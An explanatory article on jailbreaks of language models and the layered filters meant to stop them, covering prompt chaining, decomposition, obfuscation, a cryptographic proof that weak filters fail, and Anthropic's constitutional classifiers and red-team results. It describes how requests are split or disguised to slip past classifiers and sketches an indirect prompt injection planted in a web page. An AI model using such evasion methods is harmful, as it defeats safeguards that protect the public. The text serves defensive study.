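# Jailbreaks by prompt chaining and obfuscation, and the layered safety filters meant to stop them

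## What the filters around a model do, and how jailbreaks chain or disguise requests

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Because the text covers nearly everything people write about, the model learns things its developer does not want to share with every user, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of wording and arranging prompts, the messages sent to a model, that gets it to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

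The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for its failures, and later work still starts from this explanation. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying harmless, and a prompt can set these goals against each other so that a refusal would count as bad writing or disobedience. Nothing in the training guarantees that harmlessness takes priority. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. The model's pretraining covers far broader material than its safety training, so it can interpret requests in forms that the safety training never included.

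Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried. They doubted that bigger models would solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives lies in the training itself and a bigger model may only gain more abilities that safety training has not reached. They argued that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The two causes remain a hypothesis, though a prominent one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to refine them but acknowledges that nobody yet understands the failures well. Developers have since trained models against machine-written attacks and added separate classifiers, which are small programs that score text or the model's internal state for signs of harm. They also review accounts after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists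 refusals, classifiers and offline detection as layers of one defence.

### One request on its way through

As a harmless example, suppose a quiz company runs a chatbot that must not reveal the answer to tonight's final question, "Which Spanish novelist died in the same year as Shakespeare?" A contestant types the question into the chatbot.

The input filter scores the message before the model replies. If the score is high enough, the system can refuse or send the message on for a closer look. The filter sees the prompt, and perhaps the earlier conversation, but not the answer, so it has to predict what the answer would contain. If the check must finish before the reply starts, it also delays the first word. Larger classifiers need more computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's work on its own model,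 that a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of running the service.

The next layer is the model itself, which can use the whole conversation to decide how to respond. It can refuse a request or answer only the harmless part. Refusing needs no extra program at the time of use, but it does require training, and the model turns some people away by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives figures for both harmful and harmless prompts. Astra handled 99.8% of severe biology prompts safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless biology prompts it did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because attacker programs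 had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe scores these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. In an example from *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live systems, a probe scored a thank-you for a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991. The limit was 0.5, so the recipe conversation continued and the insult ended the reply after one token.

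A probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) gives the saving as about a millionfold, a figure that depends more on the size of the separate monitor than on the probe. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), probes can also in many cases be harder to get past than text filters, because they are tied to how the model processes what it is about to write. However, developers have to train a new probe for each model, since activation patterns differ between models.

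In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's system pauses a reply with a suspicious score while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then either resumes or stops for good, so even an innocent user has to wait for the check.

The output filter reads the reply as the model writes it, so unlike the input filter, it doesn't have to predict what the model will say. In the quiz, it would catch the novelist's name. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier design, which pairs a filter that reads only prompts with one that reads only replies. The output filter handles many of the common universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The input filter catches attempts to get around the output filter.

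According to Cunningham and colleagues, the two filters together added about 23% to the computing needed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys such systems, notes that Anthropic wanted to keep the wait for the first word short. The output filter therefore scores the reply token by token and halts it once the score crosses the limit, by which time the user may have read part of it. In Anthropic's newer arrangement, a probe screens all traffic and passes on only what it flags, which Anthropic says adds roughly 1% overhead.

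If the contestant gets nothing and tries eleven more times, that pattern is left to a later review, which looks at the account instead of a single message. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. The company can then restrict the account, steer the user towards a programme for vetted professionals, or suspend or ban them. This review doesn't delay replies, but it happens too late to withdraw them. It also sometimes catches the wrong people. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", because the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders.

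### Thresholds, and who pays for them

Every filter on this route produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. With a higher threshold, the system blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags or blocks.

Take an invented filter that receives 100,000 harmless requests in a day and 100 harmful ones.

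| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 of 100 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2 of 100 | 8,000 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 30 more harmful requests but also blocks 950 more harmless ones, about 32 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only 8 more harmful requests and blocks another 7,000 harmless ones, or 875 for each. Even at 0.5, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

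The best row depends on how bad one thinks each mistake is. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a harmless question about security. With weights of 50 and 5 on the invented filter's two error rates, the best threshold is 0.5, where the weighted error is 1.8%, against 3.7% at 0.9 and 7.5% at 0.2. With equal weights, the best threshold for the same filter is 0.2, which blocks 8,000 people a day.

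A low average rate of false flags can also hide a much higher rate for some users, such as people who defend networks for a living. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier for cyberattacks, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless prompts about security.

Real settings lie at the cautious end of the table. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their experimental filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and over December 2025 their finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one query in 2,000. That figure includes queries it was right to flag, so the false-positive rate cannot be noticeably higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall, the share of harmful examples that a monitor flags, as 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The examples were hard by design, and roughly one in five of the cybersecurity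 cases was missed.

The attack success rate measures the whole system from the attacker's side, as the share of attempted harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the answer breaks the safety policy and addresses what the attacker asked. An attack method that succeeds on *k* of *n* harmful requests has a success rate of *k*/*n*.

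Other studies define a successful jailbreak differently. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply, whatever its quality. Cunningham and colleagues graded replies against a list of criteria and counted one as harmful only if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. The same attack could have a much higher success rate under the looser standard, so comparing rates across papers requires checking how each paper defines success.

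A success rate per attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers patch what they find. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI also tests its models over *n* attempts, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

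### Requests in pieces and requests in disguise

A contestant who asks outright for the answer is easy to catch. Prompt chaining is harder to catch because it spreads a request over several prompts, so that no single prompt shows the whole aim. The contestant might ask for the first letter of tonight's answer, a little later for the second, and so on. A filter that scores each message alone detects only a question about a letter. Reading the messages together makes the aim obvious, which is why *AI Security Leaderboard* advises that filters take the conversation's history into account.

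A filter that sees the conversation history can still miss attacks that build up gradually. Kramár and colleagues built synthetic conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns. The probe they selected for further work missed 26% of them, compared with 9% of short, direct attacks.

Decomposition is a form of prompt chaining in which each part is acceptable alone and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. Asking for tonight's answer letter by letter does not qualify, because asking for even the first letter is improper. But the contestant could ask when Shakespeare died (1616) and then, perhaps from a different account, ask which Spanish novelist died in 1616. Teachers and pupils ask such questions every day, so a chatbot that refused them would be useless. The contestant combines the two answers in a notebook, where no system can inspect them.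 OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

Obfuscation disguises a request or an answer so that a filter misreads it while the model or the user still understands it. The contestant might put the question in one message, but in such a roundabout way that the filter does not recognise it. Or the reply might refer to Cervantes only as the man who sent a knight to fight windmills, so that a filter looking for his name finds nothing. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, with the filter in the place of the safety training. The disguise works wherever the model can interpret something that the filter cannot. Disguises tend to make the model's answers worse, although Cunningham and colleagues found that the loss varies a good deal from one disguise to another.

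Chaining and obfuscation can look alike. A request split into fragments and scattered through one long prompt resembles chaining, but it is better classed as obfuscation because the filter receives all the pieces at once. The distinction matters because the two need different defenses. A filter that interprets text better, or that evaluates the answer together with the conversation behind it, can catch a disguised request. These improvements don't catch a request split across separate conversations, because each conversation is harmless on its own. To catch it, the defender needs a record that links the conversations. Attackers can also combine the methods by disguising the pieces of a chain.

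Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party plants the instructions. Usage of the term varies. OpenAI calls prompt injection "direct" when users try to override the developer's instructions themselves, and "indirect" when the instructions come from outside content. Here the term means only the indirect kind. In the quiz, a rival company might hide an instruction in a web page for any chatbot reading it to send out tonight's answers. When the quiz host asks the chatbot to check a date, the chatbot opens the page and the planted instruction enters the conversation. The user is the victim of this attack, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. A filter on the host's messages would find only an ordinary question about a date, and a review of the account would identify only the host.

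## Why one filter on its own fails

Developers keep improving their filters, but a single filter may still not be enough, and one reason is mathematical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much weaker than the model can work, however well developers train it. The proof's main tool comes from cryptography.

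### The proof

The main theorem concerns input filters and has four premises.

1. Some prompts make the model produce harmful output.
2. Harmless users send a great variety of prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Without this premise, a filter that blocked everything would count as perfect.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model. Its makers may put questions to the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
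4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number *n*, to get r^(2^t) mod n. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more processors doesn't speed up the work. The maker chose the two prime numbers *p* and *q* whose product is *n*. Anyone who knows these primes can find the answer quickly by replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

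Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver works through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 at once. With very large primes and a very large t, the solver can need hours to get a result that the maker computes in a moment. Cryptographers assume that solvers have no shortcut because nobody has found one in decades, but this has not been proved.

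Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The result looks like a string of random digits, which a filter could reject simply for being odd. Ball and colleagues avoid this by disguising the digits as an ordinary prompt. A program that writes everyday prompts normally chooses at random among likely next words, but in the proof the digits determine those choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other, perhaps a question about the weather in Madrid. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell these prompts from ordinary ones, so it could only block them by blocking ordinary users as well.

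A second theorem shows that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. The model writes text that looks harmless, and the harm appears only after a long process in the outside world unlocks it. Ball and colleagues point out that output filtering is easy wherever harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. A further result extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

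### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that any honest model could be replaced by a malicious one that no weak filter can guard. It does not show that the models people use today are like that. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class Gluch taught at MIT, the malicious model is a new construction wrapped around the honest one. The quiz company's chatbot, for example, would answer the Madrid prompt with a weather forecast.

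Ball and colleagues accept that their model behaves in a contrived way, but they offer two replies. First, an outside body that imposes a filter on a company's model without access to its internals needs one that works for any model. This reply is good when a regulator distrusts a developer but weaker when a developer filters its own model. Second, they point out that in 2016 thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), a later group drew on Ball and colleagues' idea to build a working attack on commercial chatbots that needed no real cryptography. The "always" in that headline overstates the theorem, though.

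"Much weaker" also has a technical meaning. If the model takes *t* steps for each token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps in sequence, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a million steps. It would not cover a filter that takes a billion, even though that is only a thousandth as many as the model takes. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, illustrates the gap with Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is far smaller than the leading chatbots. That difference in size does not guarantee the difference in sequential steps that the proof requires.

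The theorem doesn't cover filters as strong as the model, or activation probes, which read the model's internals. The revised paper concludes that investment in safety "must match or exceed" investment in capability, but the proof shows only that a filter with too little computing power fails against the worst possible model. It doesn't show how much computing power would be enough.

### Four practical causes

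Ordinary attackers don't need time-lock puzzles to get past a filter. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two filters from 2024. Llama Guard 2 let through 34%, and ShieldGemma, a smaller filter from Google, let through 79%. Those prompts contained no time-lock puzzles, so the results are evidence that the filters are imperfect, not evidence for the theorem. When the researchers disguised the prompts to make them harder to read, more got through in nine of ten comparisons, which is closer to the weakness the theorem describes.

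A single filter can work when its job is narrow enough, such as blocking a short, complete list of values. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried 15,000 times to make a model reveal secrets. One output filter, which checked each reply against a list of the secret values, leaked nothing, while every other defence eventually failed. Nobody can write such a list for dangerous biology, because the same knowledge can be worded in countless ways, so a filter has to classify text by its meaning.

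A single filter can fail because it receives only part of the exchange. Suppose the contestant lists four novelists and asks which of them is tonight's answer. The reply "the third" contains no name, so a filter that reads only replies lets it through. An exchange classifier addresses this weakness by judging the reply together with the conversation. A filter can also miss a whole channel. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only filters never blocked anything in an image because the images never reached them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) traces the problem to an assumption that harm shows up in single prompts or replies. That assumption fails when an AI agent does damage through a series of harmless-looking actions, and it also fails for decomposition.

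Giving a filter more input has mixed effects. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that act in a physical setting. When one filter received the agent's camera image as well as the text of its plans, its false alarms fell from 26.8% to 18.1%. But the image also made signs of danger less prominent, which let attacks through.

Another cause is that the filter interprets prompts less well than the model does. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that the filter must accept or reject a prompt quickly on a shallow reading, while the model can reason at length about the same words. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of screening prompts, including their own, on six families of attack. Seven of the twelve let through more than half of the prompts in one family,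 which consisted of 315 harmful requests in a language that is less common in training data. The gaps also differed between filters, and one small classifier stopped every prompt in two families but none in another.

The model may hold information internally that an external text filter lacks and cannot access, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out. In *Truth Lies Deep*, Rahman (2026) trained probes on three small models and tested the probes on 100 harmful requests disguised as stories or ordinary work. Probes on an early layer flagged 58% to 65% of the requests, but probes on the last layer flagged only 18% and 22% for two of the models. This evidence is thin because Rahman gives no false-positive rate, and a probe that flagged every request, harmful or not, would score 100%.

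Strictness is the third cause. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes an extreme case, a filter called QGuard that let through no attacks at all and blocked nearly every harmless prompt too. Their own filter, SelfGrader, shows how steep the exchange can be. It asks a language model two questions about each prompt: how malicious is it, and how harmless is it, each on a scale from 0 to 100? It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible grades and averages them, which gives a malice grade *m* and a harmlessness grade *h*. The final score is

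s = ½m + ½(100 − h),

and the filter blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50. Imagine a novelist asking which poisons a Victorian detective could have detected. If *m* is 60 and *h* is 80, the score is 30 + 10 = 40 and the question passes. On the malice grade alone, 60, the filter would block it.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the harmlessness question, the share of attacks that passed the filter fell from 2.51% to 1.16%, which means it stopped about one more attack in 74. But the share of harmless prompts it blocked rose from 1.91% to 29.26%.

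Other papers show milder versions of this trade-off between stopping attacks and accepting harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering encrypted prompts, Llama Guard stopped more attacks than two rival filters but rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the rivals rejected one and three. In one set-up in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the filter caused 24 of the 27 refusals of harmless prompts, and the model caused the other three.

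Finally, each time the filter blocks one prompt and passes another, an attacker learns a little about where the limit lies. Zhang and colleagues tested this with programs that rewrote their prompts in response to feedback from the model and the filter. With Llama Guard in place, these programs succeeded on average at least 40% of the time, compared with 9% in the main comparison. The two tests used different attack methods, so feedback probably does not explain the whole rise. A developer could make refusals vaguer to reveal less, but then the novelist with the poison question would not learn what went wrong either.

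### What a second filter catches

If one filter misses an attack, a second may still stop it. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, measured how often that happens. Their system's input and output stages both run on the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini. The input stage compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. The output stage compares the model's reply with about 900 replies that earlier jailbreaks obtained.

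The test prompts came from two public collections. JailbreakRadar applies more than ten attack methods to 160 harmful instructions, and WildJailbreak gathers prompts from real conversations. For this measurement, the researchers kept only the prompts that got an unsafe answer from the target model, according to an automatic grader. They chose ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model from 2023, as the target because its safety training is weak.

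GuardrailAgent's input stage missed 13.7% of these working jailbreaks, and its output stage caught 15.9% of the ones it missed. For Llama Guard 4, which *TRACE* (2026) lists as a 2025 release, the figures were 40.8% and 13.7%. OpenAI's moderation service missed 56.2% at the input and caught 3.1% of those at the output. Scaled to 1,000 working jailbreaks, the results look like this:

| System | Stopped at input | Stopped at output | Not stopped |
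|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 438 | 17 | 545 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 592 | 56 | 352 |
| GuardrailAgent | 863 | 22 | 115 |

The second stage helped every system, but only a little. A likely reason in GuardrailAgent's case is that both stages look for resemblance to past attacks, so an attack unlike any of them can pass both. Zhang and colleagues also found a small benefit when Llama Guard checked only the replies of their target, Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 9.98% of the time without a filter and 8.79% with it. In Chang and colleagues' test, a separate system called AutoDefense caught 47.3% by checking replies alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.9%, because AutoDefense checked the replies to every working jailbreak, including the easy ones that an input filter would have removed.

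GuardrailAgent's headline figure is higher than the table suggests. Its input stage detected 93.1% of all the jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, but 86.3% of the ones that worked. Failed attacks seem easier to detect, so including them in a test raises the filter's score. The stored examples also include some of the same kinds of attack as the test, so both rates may overstate how well the system detects new attacks.

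The output stage also helps the input stage improve, which the table doesn't show. When the output stage catches an attack that the input stage missed, the system adds the prompt to its stored examples. Starting with no examples, the input stage went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It improved much less on attacks that another language model keeps rewording, because the new versions resemble the old ones less.

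Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts. A program replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. About 16% of the prompts got past the similarity check, but only 3.3% got past the whole input stage and 1.4% obtained a harmful answer. Without the rewording, 4.9% obtained a harmful answer, which suggests that the changes weakened the attacks. This was a gentle test because the program tried only to lower the similarity score. An attacker who targeted the final decision to block or allow might do better.

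### Would a large enough filter do?

These filters are small, and the theorem does not rule out a big one, which a company with enough money could build. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that if a filter could match the model, one could use the filter in place of the untrusted model. But a filter only has to answer yes or no, and a developer could train a very able model for that alone without making it useful as a chatbot. Their better argument is that somebody would then have to make the filter safe, which is as hard as making the model safe. A large language model used as a filter reads the attacker's text too, and the right text may mislead it.

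A filter's success depends on more than its raw ability. SelfGrader allows a rough test of this, because the filter and the model it guards are normally the same model and so are equally able. It did very well on average, letting through 2.5% of attacks, but it let through 11.75% of the requests in the rarer language. Its success also depended heavily on its instructions, which normally include sample requests with the correct grades. Without these samples, the same model let 70% of attacks through. GuardrailAgent gave a smaller hint of the same kind, as its detection rate at the input fell from 93.1% to 85.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini.

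Filtering also adds delay and cost. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds to check a prompt, and the model took 0.86 seconds to answer without a filter, so checking first nearly doubles the time. Other methods in the comparison took between 0.2 and 40 seconds. GuardrailAgent took 10.4 seconds for a query that went through both stages, mostly because it had to wait for the outside service that runs its language model. It cost $0.006 to $0.009 per query, or $6,000 to $9,000 a day for a million daily queries. Google DeepMind's warning about doubled running costs implies that a filter as large as a leading chatbot would cost far more.

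A larger filter should help most with the second cause, because it can interpret more disguised prompts. It should also reduce false positives, but only up to a point, because it can't distinguish a network defender from an attacker when both ask about the same software flaw in the same words. A larger filter that receives only one prompt also can't see the other prompts in a chain.

A developer can save money by using the expensive check only where it seems necessary. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* describes one such arrangement, in which a filter called Jev scores every prompt, blocks those with high scores and lets those with low scores through. It reads the model's reply only when the prompt's score falls in between, so most harmless users wait for one check instead of two. But a harmful prompt that gets a low score never reaches the second check, so the arrangement gives no protection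 against the first check's confident mistakes.

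## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from separate filters to one that reads the whole exchange

Anthropic's current filters also run a check that uses little compute on everything and a more intensive one only where it seems necessary. Anthropic developed this arrangement in stages between early 2025 and early 2026 and published test results for each stage, showing the benefits and drawbacks of each change.

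### Written rules, synthetic examples and two filters

The 2025 design starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. In an example from Anthropic's announcement (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list allows harmless subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as school chemistry, cleaning products and cosmetics, because a classifier trained only on chemistry examples about weapons would probably learn to block all chemistry. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data from it, without collecting examples by hand.

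In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues generate data using a language model without refusal training, which writes prompts for every category on the list and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals, since the classifier would learn to treat refusals as harmful if they were labelled that way. Software then translates and rewords the examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a further model invents new attacks. The researchers also add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

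The researchers use this data to train two language models as filters. The input classifier's training examples include prompts that try to get a reply nobody could understand without seeing the prompt, so the researchers already knew that a filter reading only replies could miss some attacks.

The output classifier's score after each token is an estimate of the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. But each training example has only one label, for the whole reply, so it isn't obvious what the estimate after the tenth token ought to be. Pushing every estimate towards the final label makes training stable, but it also penalises the classifier for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply. Using the highest estimate so far fits live use better, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. However, each example then corrects the classifier at only one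 token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

p = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the estimate after token *t*. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and from the highest score later.

Such a filter could detect every harmful reply and still stop it too late. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts and, when the output classifier blocked a reply, cut it off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

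They also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. The larger ones detected more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data and more varied rewording also helped.

### What testers achieved against the 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. Through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, it invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a prompting technique that got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers submitted 113 reports, but none showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

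This result is little evidence of how a practical filter would perform, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The grading was also easier to exploit than the filters. According to Sharma and colleagues, many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a software fault kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

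The researchers then ran a sample of the testers' prompts through different combinations of defences. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because testers had often changed their questions to get them past the filters. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. With an input classifier it fell to 2%, and with both input and output classifiers to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that remained. GuardrailAgent's output stage caught only 16% of what its input stage missed, although the two tests used different attacks.

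Why look for universal jailbreaks in particular, when a single harmful answer is bad enough? Sharma and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with a project of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a person with fully detailed answers completes each step with probability 95%, and that a person with half the detail completes it with probability 50%. Their best tester got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

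0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The chance of succeeding at all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13, with the unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 1 in 470,000, with the guarded one. In the paper's own simulation, the median reduction is about 100,000 times. The researchers call their mathematical model illustrative, and it has an important omission: a person whose step fails can ask another question and try again. But it shows why an attack that works on a few questions worries them much less than one that works on nearly all.

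The next version was meant to be usable. Its classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and targeted chemical weapons. They cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

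The classifiers required 23.7% more computing. The researchers calculated this figure by multiplying the number of tokens each model would read or write by Anthropic's published prices. In a sample of real traffic, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and replies only 607, so about 97% of what the classifiers had to read was input.

Anthropic then let the public try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Nearly 14,000 people took part, and the 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

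The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them. Even so, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four winners each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Their answers scored lower than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, partly because the winners moved on once they had a passing score.

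The same report, from May 2025, describes the classifiers that Anthropic deployed and warns that they might be weaker than the ones in the challenge. They were smaller, and Anthropic had set them to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company therefore also relied on fixing weaknesses quickly. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on machine-written variations of attacks from the earlier half of its test data, and the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The retraining also raised the false positive rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

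Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would still be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer.

### Two weaknesses that separate filters share

Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing showed the 2025 design was vulnerable to two forms of obfuscation. Attackers could scatter harmful content through a longer input, or get the model to give answers that look harmless out of context.

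An input filter misses a harmful request scattered across a prompt because it scores the prompt before the model processes it. Each piece is harmless on its own, and the request appears only when the model puts the pieces together. To catch it, the filter would have to predict what the model will assemble.

An output filter that receives only the response can't reliably catch attacks whose output is harmful only in the context of the prompt, because it gives the same words the same score whatever the prompt was. It must either block those words, even for innocent users, or let them through, even for attackers. Training can't solve this because the filter doesn't receive the prompt, which is what distinguishes the two cases.

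Running both filters doesn't help much either. Each scores separately, and the system stops the exchange only if one of the two scores is high enough. Both scores can be low when the harm comes from the combination of the prompt and the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard multiple-choice science questions under two such attacks, which scatter content and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model kept little of its ability under the first attack. The researchers found the gap between the two results worrying because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

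Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes earlier tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker, including models without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores. They found several universal jailbreaks in early versions of the classifiers, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. The post does not name the new structure, but the exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues published four months later, fits the description.

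### Scoring the prompt and the reply together

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input filter would. While the model writes, the classifier scores the conversation and the reply so far, updating the score with each batch of tokens. The system stores the computation for text it has already processed, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text with every batch.

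Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help with both weaknesses. Scattered content often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting it together in the reply, and a reply whose meaning depends on the prompt is easier to interpret alongside it.

The change needed no special training. The researchers took their input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the replies as well. They dropped the separate output classifier to keep the design simple, although they note that a system could use both.

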